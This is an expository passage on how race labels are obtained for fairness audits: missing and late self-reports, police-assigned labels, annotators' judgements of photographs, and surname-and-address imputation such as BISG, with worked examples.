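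An auditor can't tell that this has happened, but she can calculate how much it could change the result. She has 20 people of unknown race, of whom the system selected 4 and rejected 16. If the 4 were White and the 16 were Black, the ratio would be 0.69. If the 4 were Black and the 16 were White, the system would have selected Black applicants at a slightly higher rate than White ones. With a tenth of the labels missing, the data are compatible with both a clear failure and no disparity. Real files often have far more missing labels.

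### The pymetrics audit

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest independent audits of hiring software, had no race label for about 60% of applicants. It used records from December 2018 to December 2022 from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

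Applicants played 12 or 16 games intended to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model was therefore trained to score applicants by how closely they resembled people who already had the job. Applicants who scored above 0.5 were recommended, and a person was unlikely to read the others' applications.

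Self-reported race, in categories modelled on the federal ones, was available for 40.2% of applicants. Refusal probably explains only a small share of the missing labels. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data, and on the equivalent question about gender only 0.17% of applicants chose "Prefer Not to Say", while 52% had no entry. The researchers did not try to impute the missing labels because they had no names to work from.

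With all positions pooled, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. The company's own researchers had reported a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. About 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%) had adverse impact against Black applicants, and about 47 of 883 (5.3%) had it against Asian applicants. Of all applications from Black applicants, 26% went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants; the equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 15%. If pymetrics had recommended these applicants at the same rate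 as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

The two results are compatible because disparities in opposite directions cancel out when the jobs are pooled. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose each job has 100 White and 100 Black applicants. The tool recommends 50 White and 70 Black applicants for the warehouse job, and 60 White and 40 Black applicants for the finance job. Each group's pooled rate is 55%, so the ratio is 1.00. But the ratio is 0.67 for Black applicants to the finance job and 0.71 for White applicants to the warehouse job.

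The researchers are right to prefer the separate tests, since the EEOC guidelines are about selection for a particular job, and an average over 1,746 positions doesn't describe selection for any one of them. New York City's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor historical data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge that data. An audit that followed the example could miss every one of these positions.

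Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have underestimated the problem, because they left out applicants without a race label and positions with fewer than 30 labelled applicants. They have surely undercounted the people affected. It is less certain that they underestimated the share of positions affected, since applicants who reported their race may have fared differently from those who didn't, and the excluded positions may differ from those they kept.

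The labels also work less well across countries. Many of the applicants were outside the United States, and the most common city in the data is London. A graduate in Mumbai and a Chinese American in Chicago would both tick "Asian", though few employers would put them in the same group. Testing one position at a time reduces this problem, because most applicants for a given job presumably live in the same country.

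### Late answers

Some missing race entries are filled in only after the audit is over. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied this in records from more than 1,000 American primary care practices. The database keeps dated versions of each patient's details, so the researchers could reconstruct what an auditor would have seen on any past date. They limited the study to 5.3 million adults whose race was eventually recorded. It was recorded late for 73% of them, and for more than half the delay was at least 60 days.

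The researchers then replayed an audit of the first quarter of 2018, with 1.8 million patients. At the end of the quarter, only 59% had a recorded race. They calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group, first using only those patients and then using everyone, after all the labels had arrived. The health data stayed the same, so any difference came from the late labels.

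The early figures were off by 2.15 percentage points on average, and were usually too low because patients with late labels were older and sicker and visited more often. The gaps between groups were more accurate where the groups had similar errors. For a common diabetes test, the early figure was 5.3 points too low for both Black and white patients, so the gap between them was almost exact. For electrocardiograms, it was 4.9 points too low for white patients but only 1.1 points too low for Native American patients, so that gap was off by nearly 4 points.

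Estimates for smaller areas were less accurate. In Arkansas, the early data showed virtually no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a difference of more than 5 points. For single practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points. Imputing the missing labels from names and addresses reliably improved estimates of the gaps between groups for only three of the six outcomes.

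The dates show when a label reached the database, so the delays include slow paperwork and software and are not a measure of patients' reluctance to report their race. The delays also varied considerably between record systems. The study leaves out the roughly 11% of patients whose race was never recorded, and does not cover how an audit should treat them. For patients whose labels arrive late, an auditor can, with little effort, keep the decisions from the period fixed and repeat the calculation as labels come in. An organisation that knows which labels are late could abuse a single early audit by running it when the result would look favourable.

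### Answers that change

A person can also give a different answer when asked again. In *How Social Status Shapes Race* (2008), the sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner used a national survey that followed the same Americans over time. They compared the race people reported in 1979, when they were teenagers or in their early twenties, with the race they reported in 2002. People who had been unemployed, in prison or poor were more likely to identify as Black in 2002, and less likely to identify as white, than others who had given the same answer in 1979. Saperstein and Penner concluded that race is partly a marker of status and can change as a person's status does. If so, inequality looks more stable than it is, because some people who rise or fall in status also change racial groups.

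Kramer, DeFina and Hannon replied in *Racial Rigidity in the United States* (2016) that ordinary measurement error could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 8,000 White and 2,000 Black people never change how they identify, but that each of two surveys records 1% of them in the wrong group. Suppose also that 5% of the White people and 15% of the Black people are unemployed. The first survey then records 7,940 people as White, including 20 who identify as Black and are more likely than the others to be unemployed. The second survey records most of those 20 as Black. An analyst who looks at everyone first recorded as White will find that 1.7% of the unemployed appear to have changed from White to Black, compared with 1.2% of the employed, although nobody's identity changed.

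Alba, Insolera and Lindeman (2016), in *Is Race Really So Fluid?*, added that the changes are concentrated among Hispanic people and people of mixed ancestry, whose position in the American categories was already ambiguous. The survey also asked about "origin or descent" in 1979 but about race in 2002, which may explain some of the changes.

Saperstein and Penner objected that speaking of error assumes each person has a true race that the survey failed to record. The objection holds if error means departing from a biological fact, but not if it means a slip of the pen, which the respondent would also call a mistake. The critics have shown that such slips could explain some of the apparent effect of status, but not that they explain all of it. Few people who accept that race is a social classification would be surprised if a small part of the effect were real.

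The two explanations have opposite consequences for an audit. Random reporting errors mix the groups together and usually make a disparity look smaller. But if losing a job makes some people more likely to report that they are Black, a survey of former employees will exaggerate the racial gap in dismissals, because the dismissals affected some of the labels. An auditor can rule out this second problem by using answers people gave before the decision, which is another reason to keep the date with the label.

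## Race as recorded by other people

Police officers often decide for themselves what race to record, whereas employers and hospitals can ask people. Much of the data used for risk scores and sentencing studies takes its race column from these police entries. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, traced what happens to such an entry after the arrest. They interviewed seven people who had worked with records in police forces, prosecutors' offices, courts and prisons, and read five sets of official guidelines. These sources cover eight states and were chosen for convenience, so practice may differ elsewhere.

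### From the arrest to the prison file

Suppose police arrest a man who identifies as Hispanic. The arresting officer fills in an incident report, mostly from observation, and writes "White" under race. The jail, the prosecutor and the court treat the report as the official record of the arrest and usually take their own race entry from it.

The entry is now hard to change. Court staff may see that it doesn't match the defendant, but they regard race as irrelevant to their work, and using it in a case could break civil rights law, so nobody monitors the field for mistakes. Correcting it would also add formal paperwork to a clerk's other duties. Prosecutors have a reason to leave the entry alone too, because if they contradict the incident report about the suspect's race, the defence can argue that the police may have identified the wrong person.

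If the man goes to prison, staff there assess his security risk and decide where to house him. They consider race because gang membership often depends on it. They can change his recorded race in the prison's database without a court filing, but they don't necessarily ask him what it is. The risk assessment used in most of the states the researchers contacted has no explicit question about race, and staff may rely on court documents or on what they know of his gang connections. Prison labels are probably checked more than court labels, but many are still assigned by observers.

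### Court and prison labels against census answers

Finlay and colleagues linked criminal records from 2000 to 2019 to Census Bureau data on the same people. The court records come from ten states and the prison records from fourteen. For each person, the researchers used the most common answer about race from the 2000 census, the 2010 census and a file based on Social Security records. They broke ties by choosing Hispanic first, then generally smaller groups over larger ones. They left out answers that the bureau had edited or filled in, and all census forms from prisons and jails, because staff there may have copied the answers from their own files. Most of the remaining answers come from the person or a relative, so they are close to self-identified race but not identical to it.

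Discordance was 17% for defendants and 10% for prisoners. Each row of the table below shows the percentage of one census group that received each label in court records, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Group in census data | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander | Native American | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 95 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Black | 3 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
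| Hispanic | 69 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 46 | 16 | 1 | 28 | 1 | 8 |
| Native American | 44 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 38 | 2 |

The diagonal gives the recall for each group. In court records, recall is above 94% for White defendants and above 96% for Black defendants, but only 15–16% for Hispanic defendants, most of whom the courts record as White. Recall in prison records is much higher for Hispanic people, at 67%, and somewhat higher for Native Americans, at 50%. For Asian and Pacific Islander people, recall is only about a quarter in both court and prison records.

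The Hispanic label has high precision, since 94% of the defendants whom courts label Hispanic are also Hispanic in the census data, but five in six Hispanic defendants don't have the label. Courts apply the White label to nearly all White defendants, but a fifth of the people who have it belong to another group.

Much of this may have little to do with what officers see. Many agencies don't systematically record whether a person is Hispanic. Even among state prison departments, five of the 23 in the researchers' database supply race without ethnicity. An officer who picks "White" for a Hispanic man because the form has no better option hasn't misperceived him, and the man might have ticked "White" himself on a census form that asks about race and Hispanic origin separately. The study can't distinguish these cases from misperception. The improvement between court and prison is also uncertain,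 because only six states appear in both sets of records.

Recall varies widely between states. States with more Hispanic or Native American residents tend to record those groups more accurately, but Florida is an exception and labels fewer than half of its Hispanic defendants and prisoners as Hispanic. In Maryland, courts record only 56% of White defendants as White.

Some of the discordance could also come from the linking software joining one person's criminal record to another person's census form. Finlay and colleagues checked for this in two ways, first by comparing recorded sex, which agreed for more than 99% of men and 98% of women. This is reassuring, but they acknowledge that the check is a little too easy to pass, because the software uses sex to make the matches.

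The second check used Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. State agencies compile its records too, but applicants or their relatives report the applicant's race. The Medicaid labels agreed with the census data for 91–92% of people, including those with criminal records, compared with 83% for court labels and 90% for prison labels. Finlay and colleagues conclude that the justice system's records are uniquely poor, which seems right for the courts. But two mostly self-reported sources disagree for 8–9% of people, so most of the 10% disagreement in prison records could be of the same ordinary kind.

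### Prison statistics and risk scores

The researchers then used their transition tables to re-estimate how many people of each race are in American prisons. In 2019, for example, 8% of the prisoners whom agencies labelled White and 4% of those labelled Black were Hispanic in the census data. If agencies reported 1,000 White and 1,000 Black prisoners that year, the method would move 80 of the White prisoners and 40 of the Black prisoners to the Hispanic total. It does the same for every other pair of groups, with a new table for each year.

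For 2018 this gives about 516,000 White and 541,000 Black prisoners, which is 20% and 17% more than the 430,500 and 461,500 reported by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the federal agency that publishes the official counts. The imprisonment rate for Native Americans since 2010 comes out about 45% higher on average, and by the late 2010s it roughly equals the rate for Black Americans. The Hispanic rate barely changes.

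Errors by whoever filled in the forms don't explain most of these gaps, because the bureau already adjusts its counts with surveys in which prisoners report their own race. In its 2016 survey, 11.3% of state prisoners reported two or more races, up from 3.3% in 2004. The bureau publishes no count for this group, so those prisoners are missing from the White, Black and Native American totals. In the census data, only 0.4% of prisoners are multiracial or "Other". The two estimates differ largely because they use different self-reports.

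Finlay and colleagues point out that the bureau's figures imply an imprisonment rate for multiracial and "Other" people more than three times the Black rate, although these adults look more like White and Hispanic adults in education, income and family structure. This is a good reason to doubt the official series. But Finlay and colleagues' own method probably undercounts multiracial people, because it often reduces several answers to the most common one and the Social Security forms had no multiracial option.

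The first problem for a risk score is that recorded labels distort its audit. Of every 100 defendants whom courts record as White, about 80 are White in the census data and 16 are Hispanic. An auditor who compares false positive rates for "White" and "Hispanic" defendants is comparing a mixed group with the one-sixth of Hispanic defendants who were recorded as Hispanic. That sixth may be unrepresentative, since it comes disproportionately from places that record ethnicity. If the score wrongly flags Hispanic defendants more often than White ones, the Hispanic defendants in the White group raise that group's false positive rate and hide part of the gap. ProPublica's labels for COMPAS came from a Florida county, so its White group may well include Hispanic defendants. Missing labels also shrink small groups. At the average recall, a county with 50 Native American defendants would have about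 19 on record, too few to estimate error rates with much precision.

Officers' entries for race affect training only if the software uses race, either as an input or to apply a fairness constraint. In that case, "White" in the training data means people whom officers recorded as White. If a court later asks defendants their race and enters their answers into the same software, "White" will refer to a different group of people.

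### What moves an observer's judgement

Finlay and colleagues cite research showing that a person's name, clothing, occupation and facial features all affect the race other people see. They also cite experiments showing that people associate crime with Black identity, and suggest that this could lead police to label too many people as members of minorities. Their own table gives little support for this explanation among White defendants, since courts recorded only 2% of them as Black. The explanation fits the other groups better, since courts recorded between 10% and 16% of Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants as Black.

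The same person can also look different from one photograph to another. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a set of race labels for a large collection of photographs, describes two pictures of Barack Obama in which the lighting gave him different skin tones. In *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), Khan and Fu cite research in which observers judging race agreed more about lighter-skinned people than about darker-skinned people, and used signs of education in their judgments.

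Harris, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the impact of perception bias on social contact surveys*, review evidence that Americans misidentify the race of Native Americans more often than that of other groups, and that accuracy varies from place to place, perhaps because people are better at recognising groups they live among. They then simulated a survey in New Mexico in which people reported the race of everyone they had met that day. The simulated respondents never misidentified household members or White people, and misidentified others more often the less well they knew them. An epidemic model based on their answers underestimated infections among people who were not White. Because the simulation assumed this pattern of mistakes, it shows the direction the bias would take but is weak evidence of its size.

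An observer's own racial identity can also influence how they classify others, according to studies cited by Khan and Fu. Finlay and colleagues report that Texas highway troopers who were not White recorded drivers' race more accurately during searches than White troopers did.

### Troopers who recorded Hispanic drivers as White

That finding comes from Elizabeth Luh, one of Finlay's co-authors, who studied a case in which some of the wrong labels may have been deliberate. Until November 2015, Texas let its troopers record a driver's race by their best judgement. Then KXAN, a local television station, reported that they had recorded large numbers of minority drivers, mostly Hispanic, as White. Poynter (2016) describes a video of one stop in which a driver tells a Spanish-speaking trooper, in Spanish, that he is from Mexico, and the trooper records him as White. In the reporters' account for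 IRE, an association of investigative journalists, a man from Taiwan calls it "almost incomprehensible" that a trooper took him for White. The state's Department of Public Safety blamed a computer glitch, but within weeks it told troopers to ask drivers their race.

Luh (2022), in *Not so black and white*, proposed that troopers may record Hispanic drivers as White to hide bias in their searches. A common test for this bias compares hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband such as drugs. If troopers search Hispanic drivers on weaker suspicion than White drivers, a smaller share of those searches should find contraband. Suppose a trooper searches 100 drivers from each group and finds contraband on 30 of the Hispanic drivers and 40 of the White ones. The hit rates of 30% and 40% suggest bias against Hispanic drivers. If he records 20 of his 70 failed searches of Hispanic drivers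 as searches of White drivers, the rates become 30 out of 80 (38%) for Hispanic drivers and 40 out of 120 (33%) for White drivers, so he appears to be harder on White drivers.

Luh couldn't observe troopers' intentions, so she compared how often they recorded the wrong race after searches that found something and after searches that found nothing. A trooper who simply misjudges faces should do so equally often in both cases, but one who is hiding bias should mislabel drivers mainly after failed searches. She used surnames and home addresses to identify drivers who were very likely Hispanic, which left about 49,000 searches from 2010 to 2015. Troopers had recorded another race in about 26% of them, and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to do so after a failed search. By this measure, troopers did mislabel drivers strategically, but this accounted for only a small part of the mislabelling.

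Even this small difference could have another cause. A trooper who finds drugs usually spends longer with the driver and knows that a court may read the report, so a careless trooper would also label race more accurately after a successful search. Luh shows that the troopers with the largest differences made fewer mismatches overall, which suggests that they could recognise race well enough, but they may still have taken more care after finding drugs.

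The results for individual troopers are weaker. Luh reports that in the quarter of the force with the largest differences, mislabelling raised the recorded hit rate for Hispanic drivers by about 6 points, enough to make those troopers look unbiased. But most troopers conduct few searches, so the estimates for each are imprecise. The average difference was 4 points, and the average standard error for a single trooper was about 50. Luh also used the same searches to rank the troopers and to calculate their hit rates, so chance alone would have produced some of the 6 points. The effect disappeared after 2015, as expected if the new rule stopped the practice, but a chance effect would also have disappeared.

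The change is visible in the overall records without a statistical model. Before the rule, they showed troopers searching White drivers more than Hispanic drivers, and afterwards they showed the reverse.

Auditors can use Luh's comparison wherever the person who makes a decision also records race. If a recruiter enters each candidate's race after the interview, the auditor can ask a sample of candidates to report their own race, then compare how often the two labels differ among hired and rejected candidates. A large difference between the groups would suggest that the decision influenced the label, whatever the recruiter's reasons.

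### Labels on photographs

People who label photographs for machine learning often have only a stranger's face to go on. In 2021, Khan and Fu published an early test of how consistently these annotators apply racial categories. They used four collections of face photographs that researchers had used to check software for bias, all with nominally the same categories: Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. The labels could not be compared directly because different annotators had labelled different faces. Khan and Fu therefore trained a classifier on each collection, expecting it to learn that collection's labelling rules, and then had all four classify the same faces.

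Each classifier matched the annotators' labels on 81% to 93% of new faces from its own collection, but its average across the other three collections was only 72% to 81%. To test whether the classifiers disagreed because some had not been trained on certain kinds of face, Khan and Fu split each collection into thirds and trained a separate classifier on each third. In three of the four collections, these classifiers agreed with one another more than the original four did, even though they were trained on far fewer faces. Khan and Fu conclude that the collections have conflicting rules. The inference is reasonable, but photographs in one collection also share sources and style, which could make its classifiers agree for reasons unrelated to race.

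Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. It also varied widely within these broad groups. It was 0.94 for Icelanders but 0.49 for Sardinians, 0.96 for Koreans but 0.47 for Filipinos, and 0.89 for Gambians but 0.58 for Ethiopians. These figures are rough because each is based on at most 49 photographs. Khan and Fu suspect that agreement on Black faces is high because the collections include a narrow range of them, which would fit the lower figure for Ethiopians.

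In recent studies, how well human annotators agreed on race depended heavily on the choice of faces. Two annotators labelled race in *SynPAIN* (2025), a collection of computer-generated faces with and without expressions of pain, and agreed with a kappa of 0.92. For *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), two coders labelled the people in videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2. They agreed on race only 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53, and the researchers dropped race from their analysis. Each *SynPAIN* face had an intended race, which each annotator identified more than 90% of the time, whereas many of the people in the Sora videos apparently looked biracial or ambiguous.

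Some researchers deliberately select faces on which racial labels agree. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024), a study of synthetic voices, had 130 participants judge the race of 75 faces and kept ten faces per group, on which agreement averaged 95%. One of the rejected faces looked Black to ten people, Hispanic to another ten and something else to six. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) built a set of example faces from captioned web images and accepted a label only if three AI models all assigned the race suggested by the caption. Both procedures suit their purposes, but an audit that used only such faces would not show how a system treats people when observers disagree about their race.

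Majority votes hide disagreement in another way. In *Face4FairShifts* (2025), at least three of 66 annotators labelled each image, and the majority's choice became the final label. A face labelled by two votes to one is therefore recorded the same way as one on which all three annotators agreed. An auditor should ask for the individual votes so that she can test whether a disparity changes when she leaves out the disputed faces.

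Grading skin tone avoids racial categories, but annotators still disagree. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), they chose the same step on a ten-step scale only 38.8% of the time, but their ratings had a correlation of 0.94, so most of the disagreements must have been small. One expert labelled all 3,564 people in the collection and other annotators checked only a subset, so the published tones are largely one person's judgement.

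*UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) labels 5,103 Brazilian politicians with the race or colour each declared in official election records, rather than with annotators' judgements. The categories include *parda*, which has no direct equivalent in American lists and depends more on appearance and social perception than on ancestry. Diano and colleagues expect self-declared labels to contain less noise, but acknowledge that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what politicians declare, which would make some self-identification strategic.

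### A mistake or an accurate record

The officer's entry of "White" may accurately record how the officer saw the arrested man, even if the man doesn't identify as White. The same is true of the clerk's entry for the accounts applicant, which may differ from how the applicant identifies.

Observers' labels can carry information about how other people treat someone. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (Abramitzky, Conway and colleagues, 2026) studies American censuses from 1870 to 1920, when door-to-door enumerators classified African Americans as "Black" or, if they appeared to have some white ancestry, "Mulatto". It identifies 35,992 families in which an enumerator put two sisters, or two brothers, in different categories. Because these siblings grew up in the same household, differences in their later lives are less likely to come from family wealth or schooling.

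Girls whom enumerators recorded as Black were about 2 percentage points less likely to attend school than their sisters recorded as Mulatto, and 4.3 points less likely to be married as adults. Their future husbands had presumably never seen the census form, so the enumerators must have noticed something that other people noticed too. The researchers can't say exactly what it was, since dress and manner, as well as skin tone, affect perceived race. For brothers, the differences were small and mostly not statistically significant. The researchers think this is because employers discriminated against all men with known African ancestry, whatever their skin tone. If so, the enumerators may have recorded the brothers' appearance just as accurately, but the distinction made little difference to how employers treated them.

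An auditor therefore can't assume that a discordant label shows how someone was seen. If the form had no Hispanic option, "White" may only reflect the choices available, and a trooper who mislabels someone's race after a failed search does so knowingly. Even an honest label describes only one observer's impression. The officer's entry for the arrested man could help a study of arrests, but the judge who later sentenced him may have heard him speak Spanish and seen his surname on the file. The data don't include the judge's impression of his race.

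## Race as estimated by algorithms

Some files contain no race labels, either self-identified or ascribed. Most American lenders outside the mortgage business are not allowed to ask about race, and most states don't record it when people register to vote. To compare groups in such a file, an auditor can use an algorithm to estimate each person's race, usually from their name and address.

The standard American method for estimating race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which was first developed for health care. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) found that citations to BISG more than tripled between 2020 and 2024. According to *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023), the US Justice Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied partly on BISG in a $98 million settlement with Ally Financial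 over racially biased lending. Meta also uses BISG in its system for narrowing racial gaps in who sees housing ads.

### From a surname and an address to a probability

BISG combines two census tables. The first shows the racial make-up of everyone with a given surname, and the second shows where the members of each racial group live. Write r for a person's race, s for her surname and g for the area she lives in, which may be a postcode or something as small as a city block. The auditor wants the probability of each race given the surname and the area. By definition,

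P(r | s, g) = P(r, s, g) ÷ P(s, g)

The numerator is the probability that all three occur together, and it splits into three factors:

P(r, s, g) = P(s) × P(r | s) × P(g | r, s)

The surname table supplies P(r | s). The last factor is unavailable because the Census Bureau does not publish counts of people by race, surname and area. BISG replaces it with P(g | r), the share of all people of race r who live in area g, which comes from the second table. This is correct only if surname and location are independent given race, meaning that once the auditor knows someone is Black, her surname does not help predict where she lives.

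The denominator, P(s, g), is the sum of the same product over all races, so P(s) cancels. What remains is Bayes' rule, with the surname as the starting point and the location as new evidence:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum runs over every race r′, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black, 55% are White and 5% are of other races. Suppose also that Black people are four times as likely as everyone else to live in area X, and that White people are four times as likely as everyone else to live in area Y.

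| Step | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname alone | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Area X: multiply by 4, 1 and 1 | 1.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Area X: divide by the total, 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Area Y: multiply by 1, 4 and 1 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.05 |
| Area Y: divide by the total, 2.65 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

The factor of four means that the share of the country's Black population living in area X is four times the share of its White population living there. Black people need not be a majority in the area. In a country with five White residents for every Black one, area X would have four Black residents for every five White ones.

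A hypothetical group of 1,000 people with this surname shows whom the method misses. Of the 400 Black people, 320 live in areas like X and 80 in areas like Y. Of the 550 White people, 110 live in areas like X and 440 in areas like Y. Of the other 50 people, 10 live in each kind of area and 30 live elsewhere. The probabilities in the table are exactly right for this group. But if the auditor gives everyone the most likely label, she records everyone in X as Black and everyone in Y as White. She misses 80 Black people, a fifth of the Black people in the group, and all of them live in mostly White areas. She also records the 110 White people in X as Black.

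She could instead keep the fractions and count each person in Y as 15% Black and 83% White, though calculating an accurate disparity from those fractions is a separate problem.

### Other people's answers

BISG's estimates are ascribed labels, even though most of the data behind them are self-reports, because the census tables hold the answers of other people who share a person's surname or neighbourhood. The box the accounts applicant ticked on her own form did not affect the vendor's estimate of her race.

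Imputed labels may resemble observers' labels more than they resemble self-reports. Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB Details Differences in HMDA Reporting on Race* describes a CFPB working paper on mortgage applications, where lenders record race. Estimated probabilities matched the race lenders identified more closely than the race applicants reported, and the largest differences were for Hispanic and Black applicants. Loan officers presumably use some of the same clues as the algorithms, such as surnames, but applicants who leave the question to the lender may also differ from those who answer it.

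The census tables also have gaps. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census often undercounts minority groups, and that its surname files omit many minority surnames because too few people have them. The 2010 file lists only surnames shared by at least 100 people, which leaves out about a tenth of the population. The tables go out of date, and the 2030 census will not update them if the Census Bureau goes ahead with its September 2026 proposal to leave out race.

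Surnames are a poor guide to who is Black. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, list the ten most common surnames among Black Americans, which include Williams, Johnson and Smith. Jackson is the only one of the ten held mostly by Black people, at 53%. They attribute the overlap between Black and White surnames largely to slavery. Because of this overlap, BISG relies heavily on the address to identify Black people, and it is least accurate for those whose neighbours are mostly White.

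### When surname and location are not independent

Relatives and people from the same country often settle near each other, so the independence assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. Greengard and Gelman give the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. Lee is a common Korean surname, but many White and Black Americans have it too. Because BISG assumes that Asian residents of both places have Korean surnames equally often, it will tend to underestimate the chance that a Fort Lee resident named Lee is Asian.

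To measure the error this assumption causes, Greengard and Gelman used voter rolls from Florida and North Carolina, where voters report their own race. They built BISG's two tables from the rolls, so the inputs were exact and any error had to come from the assumption. In Florida, BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties. It underestimated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties.

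Greengard and Gelman propose a correction called raking, which scales a table of estimates up and down until its totals match known totals. They took the number of voters with each surname in each county from the voter rolls, and the racial make-up of each state's voters from a national survey. In the 2020 data, raking reduced the average error from 10% to 4% in Florida and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina. This test somewhat favours raking, because they selected voters to match the survey's racial totals, but raking was also more accurate than BISG in a second test that kept all the voters.

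Raking would be harder for a lender's auditor to use because it requires the racial make-up of the whole group as an input. For loan applicants, that is usually one of the things the auditor is trying to find out.

### First names, voter files and machine learning

A first name can add information that the surname lacks. Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) multiplies in one more factor, P(f | r), the share of people of race r who have first name f. If a Black woman in area Y has a first name three times as common among Black people as among everyone else, her estimated probability of being Black rises from 0.15 to 0.35, but White is still her most likely label. The name would have to be more than 5.5 times as common to change that.

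BIFSG also needs the stronger assumption that first name, surname and location are all independent of one another given race, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) sets out. This too is doubtful, since parents' choice of name varies with class and neighbourhood. Limited coverage of first names was another early weakness. According to Greenwald and colleagues, the most common source has only 4,250 first names and omits five of seven names that earlier research had found distinctive of Black Americans, such as Deshawn and Tyrone.

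Voter files have since helped fill such gaps. Six southern states ask voters their race, and researchers have used those files to add many more names to the tables. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of elections in Los Angeles, uses a version of BISG with these larger dictionaries because California doesn't ask voters their race. The drawback is that estimates for people elsewhere now rely on data from southern voters with the same names.

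Finer location data also improve the estimates. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) reports that matching people to postcodes gives most of the improvement and matching them to census blocks gives the best results.

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez compared the main methods on 267,212 loans from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which lent to small businesses during the Covid pandemic and let owners report their race. They tested BISG, BIFSG, estimates from the surname alone and from the postcode alone, and two machine learning systems. Zest Race Predictor (ZRP) was trained on the voter files of Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. NamePrism was trained to recognise nationalities from the names of email and Twitter users around the world. The table ranks the six methods for each group, with 1 the most accurate, by F1, a score that is high only if both precision and recall are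 high.

| Method | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname only | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode only | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| BISG | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| BIFSG | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ZRP | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| NamePrism | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

For Hispanic and Asian owners, the surname alone did better than any method that added an address. Their surnames are often distinctive, and a business address in a mostly White postcode probably weakens a correct estimate. The loan data have no home addresses, so BISG might do better on data that include them. For Black owners, the address and the first name both helped. Although more than 170 papers have cited NamePrism, its F1 score for Black owners was only about 0.2 out of 1.

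A method could classify individuals accurately and still give wrong results for groups. Every method counted too many White owners and too few Black ones. NamePrism was the worst, labelling 3% of owners Black when 24% had reported being Black. When the researchers compared how often each group borrowed from fintechs (mainly online lenders), BISG, BIFSG and ZRP all reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

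BISG can also overcount Black people. In Greenwald and colleagues' much smaller sample from the same loan programme, 6.6% of owners reported that they were Black, but the average probability BISG gave of an owner being Black was 8.7%. The two studies turned probabilities into totals differently, but the make-up of the samples probably matters more. BISG starts from the racial make-up of the whole population, and the people in a loan file are not a random sample of it. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) suggests using starting probabilities that vary with income. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) corrects the estimated disparity instead of each person's label.

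### Race from photographs

To study how BISG's errors affect the monitoring of small business lending, Greenwald and colleagues compared it with a second label, which they estimated from photographs. Their 2023 working paper, published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2024, describes the procedure. They searched for each owner on LinkedIn and kept only those whose profile listed the borrowing company. Software then reduced each face to a set of numerical features, and a model trained on about 170,000 photographs of company founders classified the owner as Black or not. The model was 91% accurate on founders outside its training data. The researchers also checked every photograph themselves and consulted the rest of the profile when the face alone was not enough to decide, so the resulting label is partly observer-assigned.

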